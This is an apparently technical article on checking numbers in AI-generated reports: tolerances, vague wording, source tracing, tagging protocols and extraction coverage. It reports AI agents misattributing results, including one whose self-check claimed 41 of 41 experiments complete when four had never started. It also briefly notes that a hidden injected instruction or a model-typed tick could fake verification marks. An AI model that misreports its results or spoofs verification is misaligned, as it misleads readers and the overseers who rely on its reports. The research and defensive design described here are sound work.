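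Rounding both values can also make a checker accept a larger error than one it rejects. With whole-number rounding, it accepts "6.4%" for a computed 5.7%, a difference of 0.7 points, because both round to 6, but it rejects "5.4%" for 5.6%, a difference of only 0.2 points. A checker can avoid this by taking *d* from the stated number, so that it compares "6.4%" with 5.7% at one decimal place and rejects it.

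### Who should choose the mode?

Solatorio's format lets the model name a policy alongside each number. This is convenient, but it also lets the model choose how strictly its own numbers are checked. A miscopied figure could pass if the model requested a loose enough policy.

An application's developers could set the tolerance, since they know its readers better than data providers do. A drug-dosing tool needs exact values, while a news summary can round. But one application might then accept a sentence that another rejects, even when both check it against the same data. Solatorio suggests that data providers publish rules with their figures, such as one decimal place for economic growth, to reduce arbitrary choices. Providers know how precise their data are but not how readers will use them, and rules from different providers may conflict when a report combines their data.

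A sensible arrangement would let the provider set the loosest acceptable rule and the application tighten it, while giving the model no control over the rule. Solatorio proves that tightening a rule can only remove "verified" marks, so the application could not pass anything the provider's rule would reject.

### Percentages, negative bases and restated figures

Some mismatches arise because a change can be measured in percent or in percentage points, and no tolerance will fix them. Apple's income tax fell from 24.1% of pre-tax income in fiscal 2024 to 15.6% in fiscal 2025, a drop of 8.5 percentage points, or 35%. "The tax rate fell 8.5%" is wrong if read literally, but many writers would mean percentage points. A checker should compute both and flag the wording if the number is correct only in the unit the writer didn't use. The tolerance needs a unit as well. A program that stores 6.4%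 as 0.064 and applies a tolerance of 0.05 will accept anything from 1.4% to 11.4%.

The usual formula for percentage change gives the wrong sign when the starting value is negative. Outside its main operations, Apple went from a net expense of $565 million in fiscal 2023 to a net income of $269 million in fiscal 2024, an improvement of $834 million. The formula gives (269 + 565) / (−565) = −148%, which implies a steep fall. Dividing by the absolute value of the starting figure gives +148%, which has the right sign but is hard to interpret. A checker can verify "improved by $834 million" but should abstain on the percentage unless the report defines it.

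A percentage change is unstable when its base is near zero. If profit rose from $0.1 million to $0.4 million, both rounded to one decimal, growth could be anything from 133% to 800%. XBRL US's *Calculated Ratio Consistency Checks* (2026), a rule for US filings that took effect in June 2026, compares ranges for ratios and skips any ratio that contains a zero, but has no special provision for negative values.

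Restatements change the source data. Suppose a company reports sales of 100, later corrects them to 96, and then reports 104 for the next year. Growth is 4% using the original figure and 8.3% using the corrected one. A tolerance wide enough to accept both would also accept many real errors. Recording which version the claim uses avoids this problem. Luo and colleagues check that the source versions match before they compare numbers, and Solatorio's records have a field that can hold the dataset version.

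### Absolute and relative tolerance

An absolute tolerance is a fixed amount, and a relative one is a percentage of the value. A tolerance of half a million dollars is negligible for Apple but is a quarter of the revenue of a firm that sells $2 million a year. XBRL US allows earnings per share to be off by one cent, which is 0.2% of $5 but half of two cents.

A relative tolerance scales with the size of the number, so it becomes too strict near zero. The 1% rule in *MM-ReportBench* is too loose for Apple's operating expenses, yet it would reject "0.2%" for growth of 0.24%, which is correctly rounded. Solatorio's formula uses the larger of a fixed tolerance, δ, and a relative one, ρ. With δ = 0.05 percentage points and ρ = 1%, the fixed tolerance applies to percentages below 5% and the relative one to those above. The half-unit rule avoids choosing between them because it sets the tolerance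 from the digits the writer gave.

### What "about", "almost" and "over" allow

The half-unit rule doesn't cover approximations such as "about $62 billion". *Natural language of uncertainty* (Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues, 2015) sketches a scheme for turning words like "about" into ranges, and Gray and colleagues reuse most of it in their Puffin software. In the table, *d* is again the decimal place of the last significant digit.

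| Wording | Range | Applied to 62 |
|---|---|---|
| no qualifier | *x* ± 0.5 × 10^(−*d*) | 61.5 to 62.5 |
| about | *x* ± 2 × 10^(−*d*) | 60 to 64 |
| around | *x* ± 10 × 10^(−*d*) | 52 to 72 |
| almost | *x* − 0.5 × 10^(−*d*) to *x* | 61.5 to 62 |
| over | *x* to *x* + 0.5 × 10^(−*d*) | 62 to 62.5 |
| above | *x* to *x* + 2 × 10^(−*d*) | 62 to 64 |
| below | *x* − 2 × 10^(−*d*) to *x* | 60 to 62 |
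| at least | *x* or more | 62 or more |

For Apple's $62.151 billion, "over $62 billion" passes and "almost $62 billion" fails, as most readers would expect. "Over $50 billion" also fails, though literally true, because it covers only $50 billion to $55 billion. Anyone who programs the scheme should use the definition of *d* from Ferson and colleagues, because *d* is described as the number of significant figures in the Puffin paper's note, which would shrink "about 700" to between 699.8 and 700.2.

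Ferson and colleagues offered the scheme as an illustration and doubted that it was the best one. They then collected 6,038 ranges from online workers, who gave the lowest and highest values a phrase could mean. The ranges for "about", "around", "approximately" and "roughly" were almost identical, whereas the scheme makes "around" five times as wide as "about". Their fitted formula predicts a width of about 7 for "about 60" and 8 for "around 60", compared with 40 and 200 in the scheme. Individual answers typically varied by a factor of nearly four in either direction. For "over" and "above", 42% of the ranges excluded the number itself.

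The evidence on numbers without a qualifier conflicts. In the same survey, 94% of the ranges for such numbers had zero width, meaning people took the number as exact. But *Hedging and rounding in numerical expressions* (2013) reports user studies in which readers treated round numbers as approximations even without a qualifier, and adding one made no difference. A checker that accepts "$60 billion" for $62.151 billion would match how readers in the 2013 studies interpreted round numbers, but it would mislead most people in the survey.

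### Why "around" may have no fixed range

Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, argue that no single interval captures "around". If 87 people came to a party, "between 60 and 80" was false, but "around 70" was not clearly false. In their model, "around *n*" means that the number lies between *n* − *y* and *n* + *y*, and the listener doesn't know *y*. Values close to *n* fall inside for nearly every possible *y*, while distant values need a large one. The listener therefore raises the probability of a value *k* according to how many intervals would include it:

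P(*k* | around *n*) ∝ P(*k*) × P(*y* ≥ |*n* − *k*|).

The resulting probabilities peak at *n* and fall off gradually, whereas "between" rules out all values outside its limits and leaves the relative odds of those inside unchanged.

This can make "around" the most informative honest choice. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) gives an example in which attendance comes in multiples of ten from 0 to 80. The speaker gives 40 people a 64% chance, 30 and 50 a 16% chance each, and 10, 20, 60 and 70 a 1% chance each. The precise statement that is certain to be true, "between 10 and 70", leaves the listener with seven equally likely values, while "around 40" makes 40 the most likely. Égré and Spector measure how much more the true number would surprise the listener than the speaker, on average. The gap is 0.65 for "around 40" and 0.89 for "between 10 and 70", so "around" conveys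 more of what the speaker knows.

The result depends on which alternatives are allowed. "Between 30 and 50" would be right 96% of the time, but the measure gives it an infinite penalty because it excludes values the speaker considers possible. Someone who accepted a 4% risk of error might still prefer it. Égré and Spector also leave out statements such as "between 30 and 50, with 96% confidence" as too cumbersome, though a written report has room for them.

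The economist Barton Lipman had earlier proved that vague language can never work better than precise language between cooperative speakers. Égré and Spector reply that their result uses a different definition of vagueness. Lipman calls a language vague when speakers vary their choice of word for the same observation. Égré and Spector call a word vague when its meaning leaves a threshold open, as "around" does, and a speaker can use such a word consistently.

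If they are right, any cutoff for "around" is the checker's policy, not part of the word's meaning. A cautious checker could accept values close to the stated number, reject distant ones and abstain in between. The case for using "around" also assumes that the speaker is uncertain. That assumption fits an estimate of crowd size, but not a figure such as 62,151 that a model has just read in a filing. Égré and Spector hold that a cooperative speaker who knows the exact quantity should give it.

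## Is it enough that the number appears in the source?

It is not enough, because the matching number may belong to a different year, measure or company. The simplest check searches the source for the reported number and passes the claim if it finds a match. Apple's income statement contains 57,467, so this check would pass "Operating expenses were $57.5 billion in fiscal 2025", although that was the total for 2024.

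Some researchers use presence checks. The materials for *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), a study of how models turn written theories into programs, include a script that requires every number in the typeset documents to appear, character for character, in a verified source document. The script will usually catch a digit that changed during typesetting, but it would miss two numbers that swapped places, because both would still be in the source.

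### Real numbers in the wrong place

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from papers written by AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by running code and saving files. These files show where each number in a paper should have come from.

For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15 resulting problems, running the experiments and writing 135 papers in total. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then judged each submission four times. The first test was an integrity gate, a list of conditions for honest reporting. One condition was that every number must trace to a log.

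Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the gate. GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the agents, wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. Of the 114 that failed, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

The agents' own checks often missed such problems. Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that all its experiments had finished, but the program took its list of experiments from an incomplete launch script. It reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

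The pass rate depends on the judge. *Beyond fabrication*, the study of agent-written papers mentioned earlier, used Claude Opus 5.5 to regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rubric. Claude passed 12, compared with six for GPT-6 Astra.

A failed gate also doesn't show whether an agent invented a number or took a real one from the wrong place. To find out, the researchers labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand:

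| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| Not found | No entry in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported claims, 47 had a matching value in the files. The share was 81% after the researchers adjusted for how they drew the sample. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but in the files that score belonged to the baseline, the older method used for comparison. Another paper reported a standard deviation as an average error.

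A presence check would have passed 50 of the 53. The researchers report that it accepted 95% of the unsupported claims in their development sample and 87% in a separate sample held back for confirmation.

Checking only that a number appears in the source lets through many invented numbers because the files contain so many values. Suppose an agent's files hold 2,000 results spread evenly between 0 and 1. At three decimals there are about 1,000 possible values, so an invented number has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^2,000, or 86%, of matching at least one result. The researchers measured the real rate by shifting 1,351 reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place. About 88% of the shifted numbers still matched a value in the files.

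This result strengthens the case against presence checks, but it weakens the study's other conclusion, that agents mostly misreport real results rather than invent them. An invented number would usually match something too, and an annotator might then label it "wrong source". In one such case, a paper gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, and the only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The researchers say only a few matches were unrelated in this way, which would support misreporting, but they do not give a count.

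### Finding the right source for a number

The checker in *Beyond fabrication* tests whether the words around a number fit the words around its match in the files. It uses no language model and works in four steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** The program takes every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It also stores the surrounding 160 characters or, for a number in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
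2. **Find candidate sources.** It searches the agent's result files and logs for values that round to the reported number. It ignores long lists of raw data, the agent's code and the paper itself.
3. **Score the context.** If *C* is the set of words around the claim and *E* the set of words in the candidate's labels and file path, the score is |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|). The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have no words in common.
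4. **Compare with decoys.** The program repeats the search for ten nearby numbers, which are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units above and below the reported one in its last decimal place. It certifies the claim if the score is at least 0.12 and beats the score of every decoy.

Suppose a paper says "Our method's mean test error was 0.153", and the program keeps the words "method", "mean", "test" and "error". The files contain three entries:

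| Labels in the file | Value | Words in common | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| method, test, error, mean | 0.1532 | 4 | 4 / (√4 × √4) = 1.00 |
| baseline, test, error, mean | 0.1612 | 3 | 3 / (√5 × √4) = 0.67 |
| timer, step, seconds | 0.1529 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last entries both round to 0.153, and the better one scores 1.00. Of the ten decoys (0.143, 0.145 and so on up to 0.163), only 0.161 matches an entry, with a score of 0.67. The reported number scores higher than every decoy, so the program certifies the claim.

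Now suppose the paper mistakenly gives the baseline's error: "Our method's mean test error was 0.161." The match scores 0.67, well above the threshold, but 0.153 is now a decoy and scores 1.00, so the program does not certify the claim.

The program rejected that claim partly by luck. If the method's true error had been 0.253, it would have been too far from the claimed value to serve as a decoy, and the program would have certified the wrong claim. This weakness comes from starting with the number and looking for a source that fits it, which VeriFin avoids. A program could instead find the entry whose labels best fit the sentence, then compare the values. That would catch the error in both cases, but it needs clear labels. Of 37 traceable claims that the real checker missed in one part of the sample, it missed 18 because a different entry, often a log line or one with a generic label, scored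 higher than the correct one.

### How well the checker worked

The researchers fixed the threshold and the decoy rule before anyone labeled a claim, so they could not adjust them to fit the labels. They made one correction afterwards. The program had been treating text copies of the agent's own paper as evidence, so they excluded these copies before drawing the confirmation sample.

Annotators judged 78 of the 85 certified claims traceable, or 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%. In the confirmation sample, the figure was 27 of 29. The two annotators, both members of the research team, agreed on 94% of the claims they both labeled. But when one of them relabeled 20 earlier claims, five labels changed, all to "wrong source", so the true precision may be somewhat lower than 92%.

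Coverage was only 23%. The checker either certifies a claim or abstains. Annotators judged 80 of the 126 uncertified claims traceable, so a reader who took "not certified" to mean "wrong" would usually be mistaken.

The context score and the decoys catch different errors. With the score alone, the program certified 103 claims, of which 95 (92%) were traceable. Adding the decoys did not change that percentage, and it left 17 correct claims uncertified. But the score alone would also have certified 19% of the deliberately shifted numbers, and the decoys cut that to 1.3%. The decoys are worth using mainly where agents may invent numbers.

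The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labeling guide, the text around each claim and the three best matches from the files. It accepted 95% of the traceable claims, compared with 49% for the checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, all of them misattributions, while the checker accepted seven. This is partly because the model accepted about twice as many claims overall. About 11% of the claims it accepted were unsupported, compared with 8% for the checker, so an acceptance from either is almost equally reliable.

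The checker and the model made few of the same errors. Of the 129 claims not used for tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. The researchers suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the remaining claims for human review.

They then ran the checker on 99 complete submissions with 14,577 claims. It certified an average of 76% of the claims in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% in those of each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 14%, although the official judge rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers, so an agent could do well by getting its headline figures right.

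The researchers attribute these gaps to differences in how traceable the agents' numbers are. They argue that the checker recognizes every agent's traceable claims equally well, because it certified about half of those in the labeled samples, both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents. However, they had aimed to draw about 40% of each submission's sample from certified claims, which makes those shares more similar. The gaps could also arise because some agents labeled their files more clearly.

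### Wrong period, unit or population

Misattribution also occurs outside research papers. Smink's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, uses the term *scoping error* for a number tied to the wrong subject, period, unit, population or condition. In one example, a company's table listed a balance of $1,701 million at the start of 2014 and $1,171 million at the end. The model reported $1,701 million as the year-end balance. Even a check that looked for the number in the 2014 column would have passed this answer.

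These errors can occur even when the arithmetic is correct. A model had to check a claim about how many people US police shot and killed between April 2020 and April 2021. One source gave 1,021 for 2020. Another stated that 73 officers were killed in 2021 and that police killed roughly 16 times as many civilians. The model multiplied 73 by 16, added the result to 1,021 and got 2,189. The sum is right and every input comes from the sources, but the total covers two full years instead of one. A checker that recomputed the sum without checking the period would confirm the total.

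Smink read 79 pieces of step-by-step reasoning from a small, seven-billion-parameter model and found scoping errors in 17 of 38 fact-checking tasks and 11 of 41 financial questions. Six of the 17 and nine of the 11 contributed to a wrong answer. These rates come from a small sample of a weak model's reasoning, so they provide little evidence about finished reports from current models.

Smink's thesis suggests that judging how a number is used is harder than finding it. Smink built a detector that extracts each number with ordinary language-processing software and then has a language model judge whether the reasoning uses the number correctly. The detector identified about 99% of the numbers correctly, but only 77% to 78% of its judgments about their use were right.

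Similar errors appear in financial writing. An investment practitioner who read memos for Luo and colleagues found figures with the wrong sign, events from outside the reporting period, and memos that treated operating cash flow and free cash flow as the same thing. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes a model that analyzed the Spanish company Amadeus IT Group using the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire AG. Every number could match those accounts and still be wrong for Amadeus IT Group. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on US company filings, has separate error categories for the wrong period, unit, company and measure. Developers can use these categories to see which part of the binding to fix.

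### Attaching the source while writing

The methods so far infer a number's source after the model has written it, which can give misleading results. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a method that searches for a part of the input that leads a model to the same answer as the whole input. If the question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the method could return only the 3. That part produces the right answer, but it doesn't show a reader that the average came from all five numbers.

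The alternative is to record a number's source when writing it. Programmers have long done this with templates, fixed sentences with blanks that software fills from a database. Scientists do it with inline code. They put a command in the text where the number should go, and software inserts the result when it builds the document.

Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, applied the idea to papers written by language models. In the linked versions of these papers, a reader can click a number to see its formula, then the table that supplied the inputs, then the output file and the lines of code that produced it. The links make a paper easier to check but don't guarantee that it is correct. In the first ten papers the system wrote from public datasets, every table matched the analysis, but two papers contained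 serious errors. One rested on a faulty analysis, and the other drew conclusions that its correct analysis did not support.

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method in which the model writes the template itself. The model receives a table and instructions to write field names instead of values. For Apple, it might write "Operating expenses were `{{opex_2025}}`", and an ordinary program would replace the field name with 62,151. A reference can also contain a calculation, such as `{{rd_2025 + sga_2025}}`, which the program carries out. The model can't miscopy the digits because it never writes them.

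The models were good at choosing the field. In summaries of 20 basketball games, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues judged more than 99% of the references correct. When they instead linked each number in ordinary text to fields with the same value, only 35% to 46% of the links were correct. Basketball tables are a hard case for value matching because they contain many small numbers that repeat. However, asking for references harmed a weaker model. On 32 questions about companies, with no examples provided, GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers fell from 94% to 66%, while GPT-4's fell from 94% to 88%.

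### How Proof-Carrying Numbers works

SymGen doesn't stop a model from typing an ordinary number next to its references. Proof-Carrying Numbers, the World Bank protocol by Solatorio, deals with this by showing the reader a mark on a number only after a program has checked it. A number without a mark counts as unverified.

The protocol has four parts. A retriever fetches records from a database and gives each one an identifier. The language model writes the answer and wraps each number in a *claim-bound token*, a tag that contains the identifier. A verifier looks up the record and compares its value with the number in the tag, using one of the matching modes described earlier. The user interface then displays the answer with the verification results.

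If Apple's operating expenses for fiscal 2025 had the identifier "a25", the model would write `<claim id="a25">62,151</claim>`. The reader would see one of three results:

- **Verified:** the number matches its record, and the reader can point at the mark to see the source.
- **Flagged:** the number has a tag but fails the check, so the interface shows a warning.
- **Bare:** the number has no tag and appears as plain text without a mark.

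The renderer, the software that prepares the answer for display, does the checking. A model can type anything, including the word "verified" or a tick, so if the model produced the marks, a malicious instruction hidden in a document could tell it to approve every number.

Solatorio states several properties as theorems and sketches a proof of each:

| Property | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Soundness | A number marked Verified matches some record under the chosen rule |
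| Completeness | A correctly tagged number that matches its record always gets the mark |
| Fail-closed behavior | A number with no tag, an unknown identifier or a failed match never gets the mark |
| Robustness to spoofing | Ticks or labels typed by the model cannot change the verifier's result |

If records are indexed by identifier, checking time grows in proportion to the number of figures. Data providers can also sign their records cryptographically, so that nobody can alter them undetected as long as the signatures and hash functions are secure.

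Most of these proofs are short because the properties follow from how the verifier works. It marks a number only when it finds a match, so every marked number has a match. A developer can still use the theorems to test whether a program follows the rules. But they describe the verifier and do not predict how reliably a model will tag its numbers. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models wrote tags with reasonable reliability, but gives no figures.

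The soundness theorem requires only a match with some record, and the matching rules compare only values, so a plain presence check could satisfy it too. The protocol is stricter because the verifier uses an identifier to look up one particular record instead of searching them all. However, the model selects that identifier, and no theorem establishes that it is the right one.

The spoofing theorem covers the verifier's result but not everything on the screen. A model could still type a tick beside an untagged number. The sample code removes old marks only from inside tags, so the false tick would stay visible unless the interface removed it separately.

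### What a valid tag can miss

The Apple figures show where tags help and where they do not. Suppose the database has one record for each amount in the income statement:

| Sentence | Does the number match the income statement? | Result with tags | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating expenses were $62.2 billion in 2025 | yes | Verified | yes |
| Operating expenses were $57.5 billion in 2025 | yes, for 2024 | Verified if the tag names the 2024 record | no |
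| Operating expenses fell to $62.2 billion in 2025 | yes | Verified | no |
| Revenue rose 6.4% in 2025 | no | Bare | yes |

The growth rate is bare because no record contains it. Proof-Carrying Numbers checks single values, and Solatorio leaves ratios, totals and other derived figures to future work. A developer could support them with tags that specify a formula and its inputs, much as SymGen does. The verifier would then compute the growth rate and compare it with 6.4%.

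A model may also fail to tag a number that does have a record. If it tags nine out of ten, a report with 50 figures will contain about five unchecked ones, and readers will have to notice the missing marks to find them. A publisher could prevent this by refusing to release a report with digits outside tags. The rule would need exceptions for dates and names such as "10-K", and it would miss numbers written as words.

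The $57.5 billion sentence is harder to catch because the tag is valid and the value matches its record. The verifier doesn't compare the record's year with the sentence, though a reader who opened the source details could spot the mismatch.

Word overlap would not solve this either. The sentence and the 2024 record share "operating" and "expenses" and differ only in the year, so the context score from *Beyond fabrication* would be high. A better check would compare the fields one by one and reject the tag if the sentence names a different company, measure or year. Tags make this easier because the program checks one record instead of thousands. The program would still need to interpret expressions such as "last year" or "the company", which depend on the surrounding text.

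The sentence "Operating expenses fell to $62.2 billion" has the right number and the right tag, but the verb is wrong, because expenses rose from $57,467 million the year before to $62,151 million. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around a correct reference can still be wrong. To catch this error, a checker would have to treat "fell" as a separate claim and compare the figures for the two years.

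Visible marks may make such errors easier to overlook. Solatorio warns that users could take a mark as approval of the whole answer. In a test with 60 people, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues showed some basketball summaries with links to the data and some without. The links cut checking time by 20% and made people 5% more confident in their answers, but people found the planted errors no more often. Those errors were wrong references, which readers could find by checking the link. The researchers did not test sentences in which the linked number was right but the words around it were wrong.

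## How much of a report can be checked this way?

A fixed program can confirm a number only if it can extract the claim and match it to an entry, and if it has an agreed formula and the data to recompute the number.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a report contains 100 quantitative claims. The checker extracts 90% of them, binds 80% of those to entries in the source, and finds an agreed formula for 70% of the bound claims. Missing data counts as a binding failure here, because a claim can't bind to an entry that doesn't exist. The number left is

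100 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 50.4,

or about half, although no single step lost more than 30%. Each rate has to be a share of the claims that survived the step before. If a developer measures each rate on all 100 claims and multiplies them, the result will be too low whenever the same difficult claims fail at several steps.

Now suppose the checker correctly verifies 45 of the 50 claims and correctly rejects the other five. The report is 90% accurate on the checked claims, but its accuracy on the 50 unchecked claims is unknown. If *c* is the coverage and *a* is the accuracy on the checked claims, the share of correct claims in the whole report lies between *ca* and *ca* + (1 − *c*). Here the range is 45% to 95%, so the 90% figure means little without the coverage.

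Leaving out coverage can also make the wrong checker look best. Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, had eight language models judge whether companies kept 1,000 promises from the filings they made before selling shares to the public. Two of the models compare as follows:

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy on judged claims | Accuracy on all 1,000 claims |
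|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.0% | 52.4% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.1% | 51.2% | 44.1% |

Of the eight models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy on the claims it judged, but Gemma 4 31B had the highest accuracy on all 1,000 claims. Haiku returned no valid judgment on 330 claims, 195 of them because its output was unusable. Accuracy on all claims counts every missing judgment as an error, which penalizes a checker that abstains for good reason. Publishing both figures, along with the share of claims judged, avoids this problem.

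Coverage figures for different checkers may also be measured from different points in the chain. VeriFin was given the TAT-DQA questions and reached a verdict on 62% to 80% of them, so its figure leaves out extraction. The misattribution checker for agent-written papers started from the text and certified only 23% of the claims.

### Claims lost during extraction

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, tested claim extraction on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. They compared their own method, Claimify, with several others, all running on the 2024 model GPT-4o. They counted the whole sentences each method missed and the separate pieces of information it missed, which they call elements. For "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a method that extracts "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes"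 has found a claim but lost both numbers.

| Method | Sentences with claims that it detected | Verifiable elements that it captured | Extracted claims that follow from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| DnD | 99.6% | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 87.4% | 96.6% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 56.1% | 99.2% |

DnD captured the most elements, but it also extracted claims from 97% of the sentences that contained none, and about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text. A checker given such a claim may flag an error that isn't in the report. Claimify avoided most such claims but missed one element in eight.

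Claimify also deliberately discards sentences whose meaning is unclear. For example, one answer suggested that solar might become the main source of US electricity in as little as ten years, but neither the question nor the answer showed when it was written. Claimify drops the whole sentence even if only one phrase is unclear, so it can lose clear numbers too. Metropolitansky and Larson left these sentences out of their coverage scores, along with fragments and headings. These exclusions removed 9% of all sentences, so the scores may overstate how much of a complete answer reaches the checker.

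An extracted claim can also lose its context. In one example, John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might find that he opposes healthcare regulations and mark the claim false. To measure this, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. The verdict changed for about 12% of Claimify's claims, and the other methods did no better. Some verdicts may have changed because the two searches returned different pages. In a financial report, the lost context is often the year, for instance when "fiscal 2024" appears only in a heading.

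Later measurements of how well models find claims differ widely. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 15 answers and the 410 claims that a model had extracted from them. They found three missing claims and one that misstated the answer. Kannan and colleagues asked ten models to find statements about companies' plans and commitments in complete filings. The models found between 18% and 83% of the claims that human annotators had marked, and at most 18% of the passages they returned matched a marked claim.

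The difference probably comes from the texts and from what counts as a claim. The filings averaged 208,000 tokens, far more than a chatbot's answer, and Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions and their annotators allowed different kinds of statements. Most reports are longer than a chatbot's answer but shorter than these filings. Numbers should also be easier to find than plans, because a program can search for digits.

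Claude Haiku 4.5 found 75% of the claims about market opportunities but only 40% of those about organization and culture, so the claims it extracted were not a representative sample of those in the document. Some models also merged two promises into one claim, so a single verdict can fail to show that the company kept only one of them.

A claim extracted without a citation may still have a source elsewhere in the report. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long research reports, uses a model to trace such claims back to earlier sentences. If one sentence cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45% and the next explains "this dramatic increase", the model applies the same citation to the second sentence. The checker then tests whether the source supports it. This raises coverage, but the check still skips claims that have no source anywhere in the report,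 such as "These new panels are durable enough to withstand a Category 4 hurricane". Readers have more reason to worry about these claims than about the cited ones.

### What fifteen accounting rules can catch

Panda's FinVerBench gives the clearest measurement of how much a fixed set of rules can catch. It tests whether a company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement agree with one another. The program uses only rules such as "assets equal liabilities plus equity", with no outside source.

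Panda took the statements of 43 large US companies from their XBRL filings and made 1,942 altered copies, each with one number changed, in most cases by between 0.5% and 20%. A program with 15 rules flagged none of the 43 unaltered sets and caught 1,026 of the altered ones, or 52.8%. The results varied greatly with the type of error:

| Planted error | Altered sets | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between two statements, such as different net incomes | 738 | 100% |
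| Wrong sum within a statement | 516 | 31% |
| Mismatch between two years | 516 | 14% |
| Other changed value | 172 | 32% |

The 52.8% therefore depends on the mix of errors that Panda planted. The program caught every mismatch between statements because it had a rule for each. It caught 288 of the other 1,204 errors, or 24%.

The study's design also partly explains why there were no false alarms. Panda chose rules that hold exactly in the unaltered data and used the same relationships to fill in some missing values, for example by computing total liabilities as assets minus equity. With only 43 unaltered sets, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%.

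When Panda extended the program to 30 rules, the program caught all the planted errors but also flagged every unaltered set. Its 100% detection rate therefore doesn't show that it can tell altered sets from unaltered ones.

The extra rules failed because the data lacked some of the lines they needed. One rule compared capital expenditure with total cash from investing. That total also includes acquisitions and the sale of investments, but capital expenditure was the only component in Panda's data, so the two amounts could differ by more than 1,000% even in correct statements.

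No reasonable tolerance covers a gap that large. For the original 15 rules, a wider tolerance only let more errors through:

| Tolerance | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 52.8% | 52.5% | 38.6% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 3.7% |

At the tightest setting, the size of an error made almost no difference to whether the program caught it. The program caught a change of 0.5% if a rule covered that line, and missed a change of 20% if none did.

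A better checker would confirm that it has every line a rule needs and abstain if it doesn't. Companies declare many of these lines in their full XBRL filings, but Panda's extract kept an average of 37 lines per company. Part of the loss comes from the extract, not from accounting rules in general.

Language models made the same mistake as the 30 rules. Panda gave 14 models a checklist of accounting relationships and 105 sets of statements, 43 of them unaltered:

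| System | Errors caught | Unaltered sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 15 fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 and six others | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4.1, for example, added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged the reported current assets of $35.0 billion as wrong. The addition was correct, but the simplified statement left out Cisco's other current assets. Of the model's 41 false alarms, 39 involved real but harmless differences of this kind, so a calculator would not have prevented them.

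The checklist may have encouraged these errors, since it listed simplified sums. Panda wrote a second prompt that warns about missing lines but has not reported results for it, so the false-alarm rates may reflect the prompt as much as the models.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also depended on decimals that a real error would not produce. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the planted errors, the model's catch rate fell from 100% to 79%, still with no false alarms. Qwen 3's rate fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%.

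### Claims that resist recomputation

Better data would recover many of the claims above. Other claims resist recomputation even when the source is complete, although a program can often check part of them:

| Kind of claim | Example | What a program can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Revenue rose because customers replaced old phones | Whether revenue and phone sales rose | Why customers bought |
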